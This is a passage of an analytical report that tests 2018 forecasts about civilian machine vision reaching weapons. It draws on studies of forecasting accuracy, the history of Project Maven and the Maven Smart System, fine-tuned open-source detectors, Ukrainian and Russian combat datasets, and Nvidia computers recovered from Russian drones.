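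Mullins used a much stricter test. An event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. Something predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, so happening before 1997 counted as a failure. Mullins's team checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more from documents published between 1964 and 2000. Of the 128 about technology, 37% succeeded. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time.

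Forecasts based on expert opinion, as most of the 2018 warnings were, did worse than that, at 17%. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded about half the time. Mullins concluded that every method, including expert opinion, beat guessing. But the statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show this is weak evidence that it was better.

Two earlier studies found that success rates varied widely with the length or subject of a forecast:

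- Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used the same 30% rule. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. (Mullins, one of the four authors, later found no such drop with distance.) They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.
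- Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge 100 innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half were good and timely, although about 80% of those on computers and communications were.

Predictions that some computing technology will exist are therefore right quite often, so being right about claims 1 and 2 did not necessarily take unusual foresight. If a forecaster had given all eight claims Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76, and six came true, the Brier score would be 0.19, the same as in the invented example. With Mullins's 37% it would be 0.33. These studies provide little evidence about claims 5, 7 and 8, which depend more on what commanders, defenders and companies decide than on whether a technology works.

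Newer evidence suggests that people have recently underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reported on a 2022 contest between specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term dangers, so being right about claim 1 would be a poor reason to trust someone about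 killer robots.

Extra information doesn't always improve forecasts either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) covers 2,393 predictions of technical advances between 2005 and 2023. Adding twenty measures of products on the market to four measures of past progress made the forecasts less accurate in most years, and the more confident ones became overconfident.

People still rarely write forecasts down and check them later. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviews attempts to predict new research topics and finds only one line of work that scored its forecasts against an outside threshold. Those forecasts passed in six of nine fields. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that too few AI predictions have been settled to show whose probabilities deserve trust. The warnings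 about machine vision are useful partly because enough time has passed to check them.

### Four grades of evidence

Mullins's researchers looked for at least two independent sources for each event and recorded how much interpretation each verdict needed. Claims about weapons deserve more suspicion than claims about crop yields, because nearly everyone who knows the facts has a reason to slant them.

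Recovered hardware or code is the best evidence of what a weapon contains. Someone can take apart a crashed drone and publish photographs of its parts, or extract and identify its software. This evidence rarely shows how operators used the weapon, and a single drone might be an experiment. The people who recover a weapon are usually the ones it was fired at, so it is better if outsiders can examine it too.

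Official statements include contracts, budgets, military doctrine and what officers say in public. They are most convincing when they embarrass the government that makes them, and much less convincing when a ministry praises its own weapons or describes the enemy's.

Investigative reporting relies on leaked documents and insiders. It is often the only evidence of how people behave, such as how long an officer looks at a target before approving it. Readers usually can't check anonymous sources, so a report is much stronger when a second outlet independently finds the same thing.

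A manufacturer's claim is the weakest evidence. Companies exaggerate their weapons' abilities to customers and sometimes understate them to critics. A brochure may show that a product is for sale, but it rarely shows that the product works in combat.

This order suits claim 2 best. For claim 5, wreckage is nearly useless as evidence, and good reporting may be the strongest evidence anyone will get. A maker's word alone can't establish any of the eight claims.

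## Did commercial vision software enter American targeting?

Commercial vision software did enter American targeting, as Project Maven shows. Maven supports claim 1, on analysing surveillance images, and claim 4, on the drift from analysis to target nomination. However, Maven's leaders seem to have wanted targeting all along, so the move to target nomination may not have been a drift.

The Pentagon keeps Maven's budget secret, and since the dispute over Google it has shielded the project from freedom of information requests. Much of what outsiders know comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who conducted hundreds of interviews for a book on it. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Her account includes much that embarrasses the Pentagon, which makes it more believable.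 But other writers on Maven rely on her reporting, so a number that appears in several places may have only one source.

### The first model and its first users

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked Colonel Cukor's idea of using AI to analyze drone video and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. Work was impressed and approved Project Maven in April 2017.

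Maven took the idea of labelling objects in video from civilian software. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that commercial and open-source tools were already doing this. The Maven team used a famous example in a presentation, in which James Bond rides a motorcycle through a market while words such as "motorbike" and "basket" appear around him. Manson doesn't name the tool in the interview or link Maven's first model to a particular free detector.

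Work wanted the software in the field by the end of 2017, and Cukor's team met that deadline. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people and partly because somebody on the team knew a commander there. The armed services were mostly resisting the project.

The special operations troops who received the software found it useless and disconnected it. The detector treated video as a series of separate pictures, so the box around a truck could flicker on and off from frame to frame. It also marked almost everything, which distracted the people watching the screen. Even installing it on old military computers, with all their security checks, was a struggle.

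Maven then sent someone who understood the work of drone analysts. This person worked for the unit for free and persuaded the analysts to try again, adjusting the display as they went. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon or anything else carried on the person's shoulder. Even the person whose job was to sell Maven to the unit had come to expect that it would never work. The breakthrough came in a live raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

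More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. That can be good enough for a raid, where an analyst can dismiss a false detection at a glance and a missed gunman could kill someone. It would be dangerous anywhere that nobody checks the detections. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

In 2018 Maven spread to over 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. By then its algorithms were also analysing text, photographs, security cameras and footage from balloons. The number of sites probably overstates how much people used the software, since staff at many sites were reluctant to use it. The count would have included the base in Somalia even while the software there was unplugged.

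### Google's contract and its successors

Google won its 18-month Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor that kept Google's name out of view. Google executives played the contract down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept revealed that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Cukor had wanted to work with DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, and then with the research team Google Brain, but he got neither and ended up with Google's cloud business, which was looking for customers. According to Manson's interview with Hendrix, the cloud business was to produce the algorithms that identify objects in drone video and build a display, a kind of Google Earth for war, that would show those objects on a map with their coordinates. Google's public statement that it was providing parts of TensorFlow was therefore incomplete, and the Electronic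 Frontier Foundation had been right to suspect that the company was also providing expertise.

In June 2018, after the protests, Google told its staff that it would not renew its Maven contract. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards while another company maintained them. The Intercept obtained an email in which a Google executive, Kent Walker, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier.

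This lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the company that was maintaining the algorithms and stopped its Maven work. Kraus does not name the company, but Wingfield and Gold, in *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*, reported at the time that Apple had ended the Maven work of a startup it had recently bought. GeekWire named the startup as Xnor.ai, which had developed a low-power chip that could detect people. The buyer, date and project all match, so it was probably the same company. But the source behind the story described Xnor.ai as working on Maven with another startup, Clarifai, and GeekWire does not link Xnor.ai to Google's algorithms.

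A model in military use needs retraining when the cameras, the landscape or the enemy's vehicles change. Apple could end the work because it now employed the engineers who would do the retraining.

Maven continued, with Microsoft and Amazon replacing Google. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, counted at least 21 software and AI companies in the project, and her interviewees thought there might have been as many as 70. ECS Federal added and dropped companies in a 90-day cycle of development and testing, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task, so it could lose a supplier without stopping. IBM, Clarifai and the satellite company Maxar took part at some point. Nearly a quarter of the companies were less than ten years old, and some worked at a loss. Google also returned to military work and had a new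 Pentagon AI contract by May 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

Claim 1 is true on this evidence. By 2022 at the latest, American forces were using civilian companies' models to support a real war, well beyond any pilot project. The claim was very easy to get right, because Maven was already under way when the 2018 warnings appeared.

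It is less clear how civilian the models themselves were. The methods and many of the companies came from the civilian world, but developers trained the models on military footage. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether the developers started from models pretrained on public photographs. ECS, as the contractor now calls itself, says it has delivered more than 1,500 models, some commercial and some government-owned, but does not say how many of each.

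### From labelling video to nominating targets

Maven's first users saw detections as boxes on video they were already watching. If an object interested them, they still had to work out its location and pass it to the people who controlled the weapons. Cukor wanted a dot that an officer could click to get the coordinates and begin an attack.

After Google's decision, Cukor took this idea to Palantir, a data company with CIA backing. He had helped to introduce its software in Afghanistan in 2011, where it gathered fingerprints, weather records and other clues about who was making roadside bombs. The software gained 250 users in eight weeks, and it once showed that American troops had raided the same place at least 20 times. Palantir was at first unwilling to build only a display, because it wanted to do the data analysis too. Over six months it developed a prototype in competition with other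 companies, and the prototype became the Maven Smart System.

The Smart System joins two technologies with different origins, and only one of them is evidence about civilian machine vision.

| | Maven's vision models | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Marks and labels objects in drone and satellite images | Combines those detections with other intelligence on a map, and helps staff to choose weapons and send orders |
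| Main suppliers | Many companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and, until 2019, Google | Palantir |
| Origin | Civilian image recognition, with further training on military images | Data integration for intelligence and military customers |

Palantir is a commercial company, but soldiers were using its data software years before Maven existed, so its success is not evidence that a civilian tool was turned to military use. Maven's detection models and Palantir's software also depend on each other less than their shared name suggests. ECS, which manages the models, stresses that many programs can use Maven's detections, though it has a commercial reason to say so because Palantir supplies the best-known program.

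The Smart System turned detections into proposed targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026. He clicked on an object the software had found, which moved it to a list for action. The system then offered ways to attack it, and once he chose one, the order could be sent. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* adds that staff can compare weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Stanley said this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The software thus covers nearly all of the Air Force's six steps, from finding a target to checking the damage, though object detectors do only part of the work.

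The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys quickly to crises, began testing the system for targeting in 2020. Its exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, started with simulations and finished with units firing live rounds at practice targets. According to Probasco's study, one soldier at first said bluntly that the system did not work. The Army had originally given the project to an intelligence brigade, and the move towards artillery used up money that intelligence officials had meant to spend on analysis.

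Probasco reports that about 20 people using the Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of over 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and she does not publish the performance measure behind it. Much of the saving in staff must have come from putting the information in one place, which doesn't require machine vision.

The system's first big test was Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell, and the models proved poor at recognising tanks and performed badly in snow. Staff gathered new satellite pictures, many showing the Russian column heading for Kyiv. They pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and had the models retrained overnight.

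By May the corps was frequently passing what it called "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. Each included the time, the elevation and a slightly imprecise location of something Ukraine might want to strike. The Americans avoided the word "target" because it might suggest that they were fighting Russia themselves. After the United States supplied HIMARS launchers, which fire GPS-guided missiles, Ukraine could strike these points more easily. On some days the corps shared about 70 points with Maven's help, and on the record day it shared 267.

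This was target nomination in all but name, since American staff proposed targets and Ukrainian officers decided whether to attack. The numbers are less informative about the vision software because they count points that the corps passed on and don't separate those an algorithm found from those that came from intercepted signals or an analyst's own search.

American forces were soon using the models for their own strikes. TechSpot, summarising a February 2024 Bloomberg interview with Schuyler Moore, U.S. Central Command's chief technology officer, reports that algorithms had helped to identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore also said they had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen. Given her position, this is an official admission as well as a boast. She dated the change to the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. That seems to conflict with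 the earlier uses in Somalia and Ukraine if she meant the first use in any war, but it makes sense if she meant when her own command started to rely on the software.

Claim 4 is therefore true, though it excludes software made for targeting from the start, which might rule out Maven. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, that Cukor and his backers always intended to target people and objects with AI, while officials were assuring the public that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. But the early models only marked video, and the quarrel over money suggests that the people involved saw the change of use as real. It would also be unfair to mark the academics down because officials had hidden their plans.

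The academics did misjudge how the change would happen. They expected commanders to trust the software more as it became more reliable. Cukor wanted to use minimally tested systems in real wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them.

### How accurate are the models?

Few measurements of Maven's accuracy are public. In test results published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it was less accurate in other surroundings.

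These figures seem to measure recall, in which case they would leave out false alarms. Speed also matters. Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's satellite images. Without a detector, nobody would look at most of those images, so even a mediocre 60% detector can still be very useful to people who check its results.

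Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that the algorithms got worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve them. Operators sometimes switched an algorithm off when its accuracy dropped. This was a useful safeguard, but it depended on someone noticing the drop.

The models have had more trouble on drones. The Pentagon collected a large set of images of Chinese ships to adapt Maven's algorithms for cheap drones that might help defend Taiwan. In the summer of 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, spray on a small boat's camera lens could make the algorithms lose track of a vessel, and the software was difficult to fit to many different drones. Some drone makers preferred their own software.

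Official claims of success are mostly about volume. Frank Whitworth, who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said Maven had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had since raised it to 5,000. These figures don't measure how many detections were correct. The number of targets a force can hit also depends on its aircraft and missiles.

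### Why Maven became a "program of record" twice

A program of record is one that the Pentagon has formally approved and entered in its budget, which usually brings steadier funding. One half of Maven became a program of record in 2023 and the other in 2026, which is why accounts give different dates.

In 2022 the Pentagon decided to divide Maven. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency took over the image analysis, including the vision models, in January 2023. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. The agency's half officially became a program of record on 7 November 2023, Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* reported.

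Probasco noted in August 2024 that Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, was still not a program of record and had no guaranteed long-term funding. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make it one by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes his memo, which also moved management of the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office and put all its contracts under an existing Army agreement. The 2023 date is more relevant to claims 1 and 4 because that is when civilian-derived vision models became a permanent part of American intelligence work.

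The Smart System had meanwhile grown quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to supply thousands of users at five regional and functional commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The system had more than 20,000 users by then, and over 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its licences again the following month.

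Few of those 100,000 people can be choosing targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, and staff also use it to follow the weather and the position of their own troops. The user numbers are therefore poor evidence of how much anyone uses the vision models, though they do indicate Palantir's success.

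### NATO, Iran and Venezuela

NATO bought its own version of the Smart System in the spring of 2025, and by October ten member states were trying to get it for their own forces. Neither fact shows that allies have used the system in an attack.

The largest reported use is in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 12,000 by early April. CSIS states that the Smart System helped with the first day's strikes and calls their number a tenfold increase on what was possible before. Central Command has acknowledged using several AI tools but has not named Maven. Manson's reporting named it, and Bloomberg (2026) described it as widely used against Iran. Manson works for Bloomberg, so the two sources are not fully independent, but there is little reason to doubt them.

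The number of strikes is weak evidence that the vision models caused the increase. Staff can prepare an opening attack long in advance, and they do not need a detector to find fixed sites such as air bases. They do need one to find moving launchers, but Central Command has not published how many of the 12,000 targets were moving launchers, or how many targets the software detected first. Manson cautioned that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

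The evidence on Venezuela is even weaker. Kraus writes that Maven's software reportedly supported the capture of President Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. CSIS, citing press reports, says only that the Pentagon used the language model Claude in the operation, through a Palantir system that the reports did not specify. Claude may have summarised documents or helped with planning, and neither account shows that an object detector found anyone.

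## Did open-source models, public datasets and consumer chips reach weapons?

Google could stop working on Project Maven, but nobody can withdraw a detector that thousands of people have already downloaded. Claim 2 is true if such a free detector, fine-tuned or not, has run on a weapon in combat.

Open-source models, public datasets and consumer chips probably did reach weapons, but the evidence is weakest for the models, which matter most to the claim. Investigators have identified the computers in Russian weapons down to the product name, and developers talk fairly openly about where they get their training images, but they hardly ever name the models.

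### Free models

Redmon stopped developing YOLO, but other people kept releasing versions under the name, and by 2025 they had reached version 12. Most versions come in several sizes, from "nano", for small computers, to "extra-large". The models are free to download and usually come pretrained on the COCO image set.

Solovei (2025), in *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, a bachelor's thesis from Kyiv, adapted YOLOv8 nano for a drone's onboard computer. He merged public datasets of labelled images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other vehicles, then filtered them because many of the images were poor. Fine-tuning raised the downloaded model's mean average precision (mAP) on his images from 0.305 to 0.736 at the lenient 50% overlap threshold, and from 0.169 to 0.512 on the stricter COCO measure.

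The downloaded model had never learned the label "tank", so its score of 0.305 probably came mostly from the civilian people and vehicles that Solovei had added to his images for ethical reasons. COCO has labels for people, cars and trucks.

The two scores measure what fine-tuning added to a pretrained model. To find out how much pretraining helped, Solovei would have needed another model trained only on the military images. All his images also came from the same merged collection, so the detector would probably do worse over a real front line. But he got this far without a contract or help from an army.

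Russian researchers also work with the YOLO family of detectors. *Comparative analysis of neural network models for detecting unmanned aerial vehicles*, by Vychegzhanin, Tatarinova and Myshkin, tests versions from YOLOv3, Redmon and Farhadi's 2018 detector, to YOLO12 on spotting drones in real time. Two of the researchers work at a university in Kirov and the third at a computer research institute there. Drone detection is useful to airports as well as air-defence units, and the paper doesn't describe a weapon.

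Papers and theses like these are easy to find because universities publish their work and arms makers mostly don't. They show that people on both sides could adapt a free detector, which was not in serious doubt by 2025.

The best evidence about fielded weapons comes from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, conducted for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the war up to the end of 2024. According to the report, Ukrainian engineers increasingly used open-source frameworks and existing vision models to save time and money. This made most sense for expendable drones, where a custom-made model is rarely worth its price.

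Nearly everyone in the field uses an open-source framework such as TensorFlow, so finding one in a weapon would be about as informative as knowing the weapon's programming language. Using an existing vision model would be much closer to what claim 2 requires, but CSIS does not name one.

One product CSIS describes comes close. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on for strike drones with a pretrained model that recognises infantry, civilian cars, artillery, tanks and other objects. The company trained it on "open-source data", which in military usage means material that anyone can find, so the term doesn't identify who made the model. ZIR was also using ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with drone hobbyists, to try to build a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself.

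Outsiders rarely learn which model a weapon carries because developers hide it. Ukrainian companies, for example, encrypt the software on their drones. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. Encrypting the software also prevents independent researchers from inspecting it.

Russian engineers did not always encrypt their drones' computers. A Molniya attack drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had an unencrypted computer, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. But the published findings don't identify the model or where it came from.

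The evidence for claim 2 is mostly developers' accounts of their own work. They have little reason to lie about using a free model, since customers are more impressed by a proprietary one. Engineers short of time and money were also unlikely to ignore detectors that students were already training to recognise tanks. But no published teardown appears to have found a fine-tuned public detector in a weapon, so claim 2 is less certain than claims 1 and 4.

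### From public photographs to combat video

COCO labels 80 kinds of object, including people, boats and teddy bears, and most of its photographs show them from roughly eye level. A truck seen from a drone high overhead may look like a small rectangle.

In 2018 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies released xView, a free set of satellite images in which people had drawn boxes around about a million objects. The 60 kinds of object include buses, excavators and container ships, but no tanks or artillery. They also ran a public contest to find the best detector. The military was giving data to civilians in the hope of getting better detectors back.

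Developers could not train a detector to recognise a Russian howitzer under a net with either dataset, so they needed pictures of the war. According to CSIS, companies collected some from their own combat flights and some from social media, where drone footage is plentiful. They usually trained small models on small sets of images. Small models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

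Ukraine's largest known collection of training data began with video from roadside cameras. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. A group of volunteers, later the defence ministry's Avengers team, gathered video from fixed cameras along main roads and labelled the Russian vehicles in it. The models they trained helped track the invading columns. After the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, far less of their equipment drove along roads with cameras, and the models became much less useful.

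The team switched to drone footage, in which object size and viewing angle vary much more. The ministry didn't have enough people to label it all, so volunteers and private companies helped, following written rules on matters such as image resolution and season. The team also kept some images out of training to use for testing. These might show a given tank in different paint, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Scores on images like these are a better guide to battlefield performance than Solovei's could be.

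The ministry lets approved companies train models on selected images inside its own system, Avengers Labs. In August 2026 it announced wider access to the platform for Ukrainian arms makers, according to *Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою*, a report on the Ukrainian news site Texty. The platform held about 5 million images and video frames by then. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain became its first foreign partner later that month. Up to 12 British firms may train models there, but the data may not leave the platform, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

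The ministry says systems trained on the collection analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. It wants partners for the platform, so it has a reason to present the figure favourably. "Help to identify" could mean anything from spotting a tank first to confirming one a soldier had already found.

The first technology from the British partnership is meant to watch for "protestors and hostile actors" at a military site in Britain. British officials say it could later protect airports, prisons and railways. If that happens, combat images will have improved the surveillance of civilians, the reverse of the civilian-to-military transfer that the 2018 warnings described.

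*Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, had released a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war for NATO and Ukrainian users. This collection is longer than the one in Avengers Labs, whose 5 million frames would fill less than two days of video at 30 frames a second.

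The difference in usefulness is probably much smaller than these numbers suggest. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and long stretches of drone footage show empty fields. Detectors also learn mainly from objects that people have labelled, so hours of footage are a poor measure of how much they could learn.

According to its defence ministry, Russia has followed the same path. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that the ministry has its own platform giving drone developers access to combat data, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the figure rests on the ministry's claim alone.

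Combat footage has become scarcer than the software that analyzes it. Anyone can still download an object-detection model, but Ukraine restricts access to its combat images and shares them with allies. When Brundage and colleagues looked for points of control in 2018, they paid less attention to images than to drones, code and cloud services, but images proved easier for an army to restrict.

### Research papers and surveillance patents

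Civilian research can also reach armies and police forces through published ideas. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced the use of computer-vision papers in patents for surveillance technology. According to the publisher's press release, on Scimex's page *Big Brother IS watching you!*, they examined more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers.

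The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, everyday activities or where they live. Papers often called people "objects", which can hide what a technique is for. Birhane's university, Trinity College Dublin, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the leading institutions. The United States and China were the leading countries by a wide margin.

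The conference published far more papers in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so the number cited in surveillance patents could have risen fivefold without any increase in the share cited. But inventors had less time to cite the later papers, which would make the true rise larger.

The 90% figure also needs care, since extracting data about people isn't the same as spying on them. A program that helps a car avoid pedestrians does it too. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study of Maven, used a narrower count for papers from 2015 to 2019, looking for research on algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It cautioned that any one concern may involve only a small part of computer-vision research.

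The *Nature* study is weak evidence about weapons. A patent may cite a paper only as background, and many patents never become products. Armies also keep some inventions secret, so the military share would be hard to see in public patents. Jathan Sadowski, in a commentary published with the study, wrote of surveillance uses "by the military, police, and profit-driven corporations", but watching people is several steps away from attacking them. The study does support the more general point that civilian vision research had reached technology for monitoring people long before the war in Ukraine.

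Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN found a more direct example. In 2022, Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, discussed cameras for drones, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for automatically recognising military equipment, finding objects in images and guiding aircraft. He is only one researcher, and a patent doesn't show that the invention was built. But his patents were about military targets from the start, whereas the *Nature* study has to infer the purpose of patents from a much broader category.

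### Consumer computers in Russian weapons

The evidence on chips is far better, mostly because of War & Sanctions, a website where Ukraine's military intelligence service catalogues foreign parts from Russian weapons. On 2 March 2026 it listed 5,534 parts from 190 weapons, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. A typical entry, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (War & Sanctions, 2025), covers a version of the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia calls the Geran-2. It includes a photograph of an Nvidia computer, the names of the product and manufacturer, and an invitation to get in touch with better information.

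The computer in that entry is an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer with a graphics processor. Engineers use Jetsons to run neural networks on board robots, cameras and other machines. They cost a few hundred dollars. The one in the Geran-2 was a developer kit, the version Nvidia sells for prototyping.

The table lists the main Jetson finds that investigators have made public. The sale dates are for the computer or its product family.

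| Russian weapon | Nvidia computer | On sale since | Publicly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet loitering munition | Jetson TX2 | 2017 | March 2023 |
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin, in a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer | 2022–23 | June 2025 |
| Geran-2 attack drone, MS version | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | 2023 | June 2025 |
| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | 2022–23 | August 2026 |
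| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | 2023 | August 2026 |

The apparent drop in the lag, from six years for the Lancet to a little over two for the Geran-2, overstates the acceleration. Russia had no war on this scale before 2022, so it had less reason to hurry in 2017. Moving to a newer product in the same range is also much easier than adopting the first one. The lags are all upper limits, because a weapon may fly for months or years before anyone recovers a readable one and publishes the result.

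The Lancet find is the earliest. Faragasso reviewed public photographs of captured and dismantled Lancets, including a teardown that Ukrainians had shown in March 2023, in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. Faragasso concluded that the Jetson enabled the drone to seek and follow particular objects, which goes somewhat beyond what a photograph of a circuit board can show. Elsewhere the report says more cautiously that Russian designers "can program" such a computer to do this.

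Three years later the Lancet was still in production. *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (Hubina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence published details of the parts in the Lancet and another loitering munition, the Scalpel, after wreckage from an attack on Kyiv on 16 March 2026 turned out to be a Lancet. The update covered 62 electronic parts, mostly foreign, and again included an Nvidia Jetson, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

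A Jetson in the wreckage is good evidence that the designers wanted to run a neural network on board, since cheaper computers can do most other jobs. It doesn't show what the network did. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying only that the computer in the S-71M missile "may indicate" the use of AI. Investigators identified 35 foreign and Russian electronic components in the missile, including a seeker that homes in on radar signals, so it had another way to find some of its targets.

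The evidence on the V2U is more confusing. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the intelligence service as saying that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* supports this with Ukrainian analysis that found no parts through which an operator could control it. But Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the V2U has a two-way link over the mobile phone network. Russia may have built versions with and without the link. Either way, the drone had the same computer, so investigators had to examine its radio equipment to judge how much an operator could do.

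The Raspberry Pi is an even clearer example of why a consumer computer is not proof of machine vision. It is the size of a credit card, popular in schools and with hobbyists, and much less powerful than a Jetson. Litnarovych's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia's Geran Strike Drone Despite Santions* reports a claim by a Telegram channel linked to the Ukrainian armed forces that more than 40,000 of them have gone into Geran drones. They sit in a telemetry unit, which handles data about the drone's flight. Nobody has shown that they interpret images, so even if the figure is right, it does not support claim 2. The same report describes a reconnaissance version of the Molniya with a newer Raspberry Pi and a Chinese minicomputer running a licensed copy of Windows 11, again with no evidence that either computer recognises anything.

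Some weapons use small computers to process images. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, the Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones use a navigation module called "Susanin", built around a Raspberry Pi-class computer. The module is a cheap descendant of DSMAC, the Tomahawk missile's image-matching navigation system. Computers of similar power can also steer a drone towards a target that an operator has chosen. Molfar and AIN associate detecting and classifying targets with stronger computers such as the Jetson Orin.

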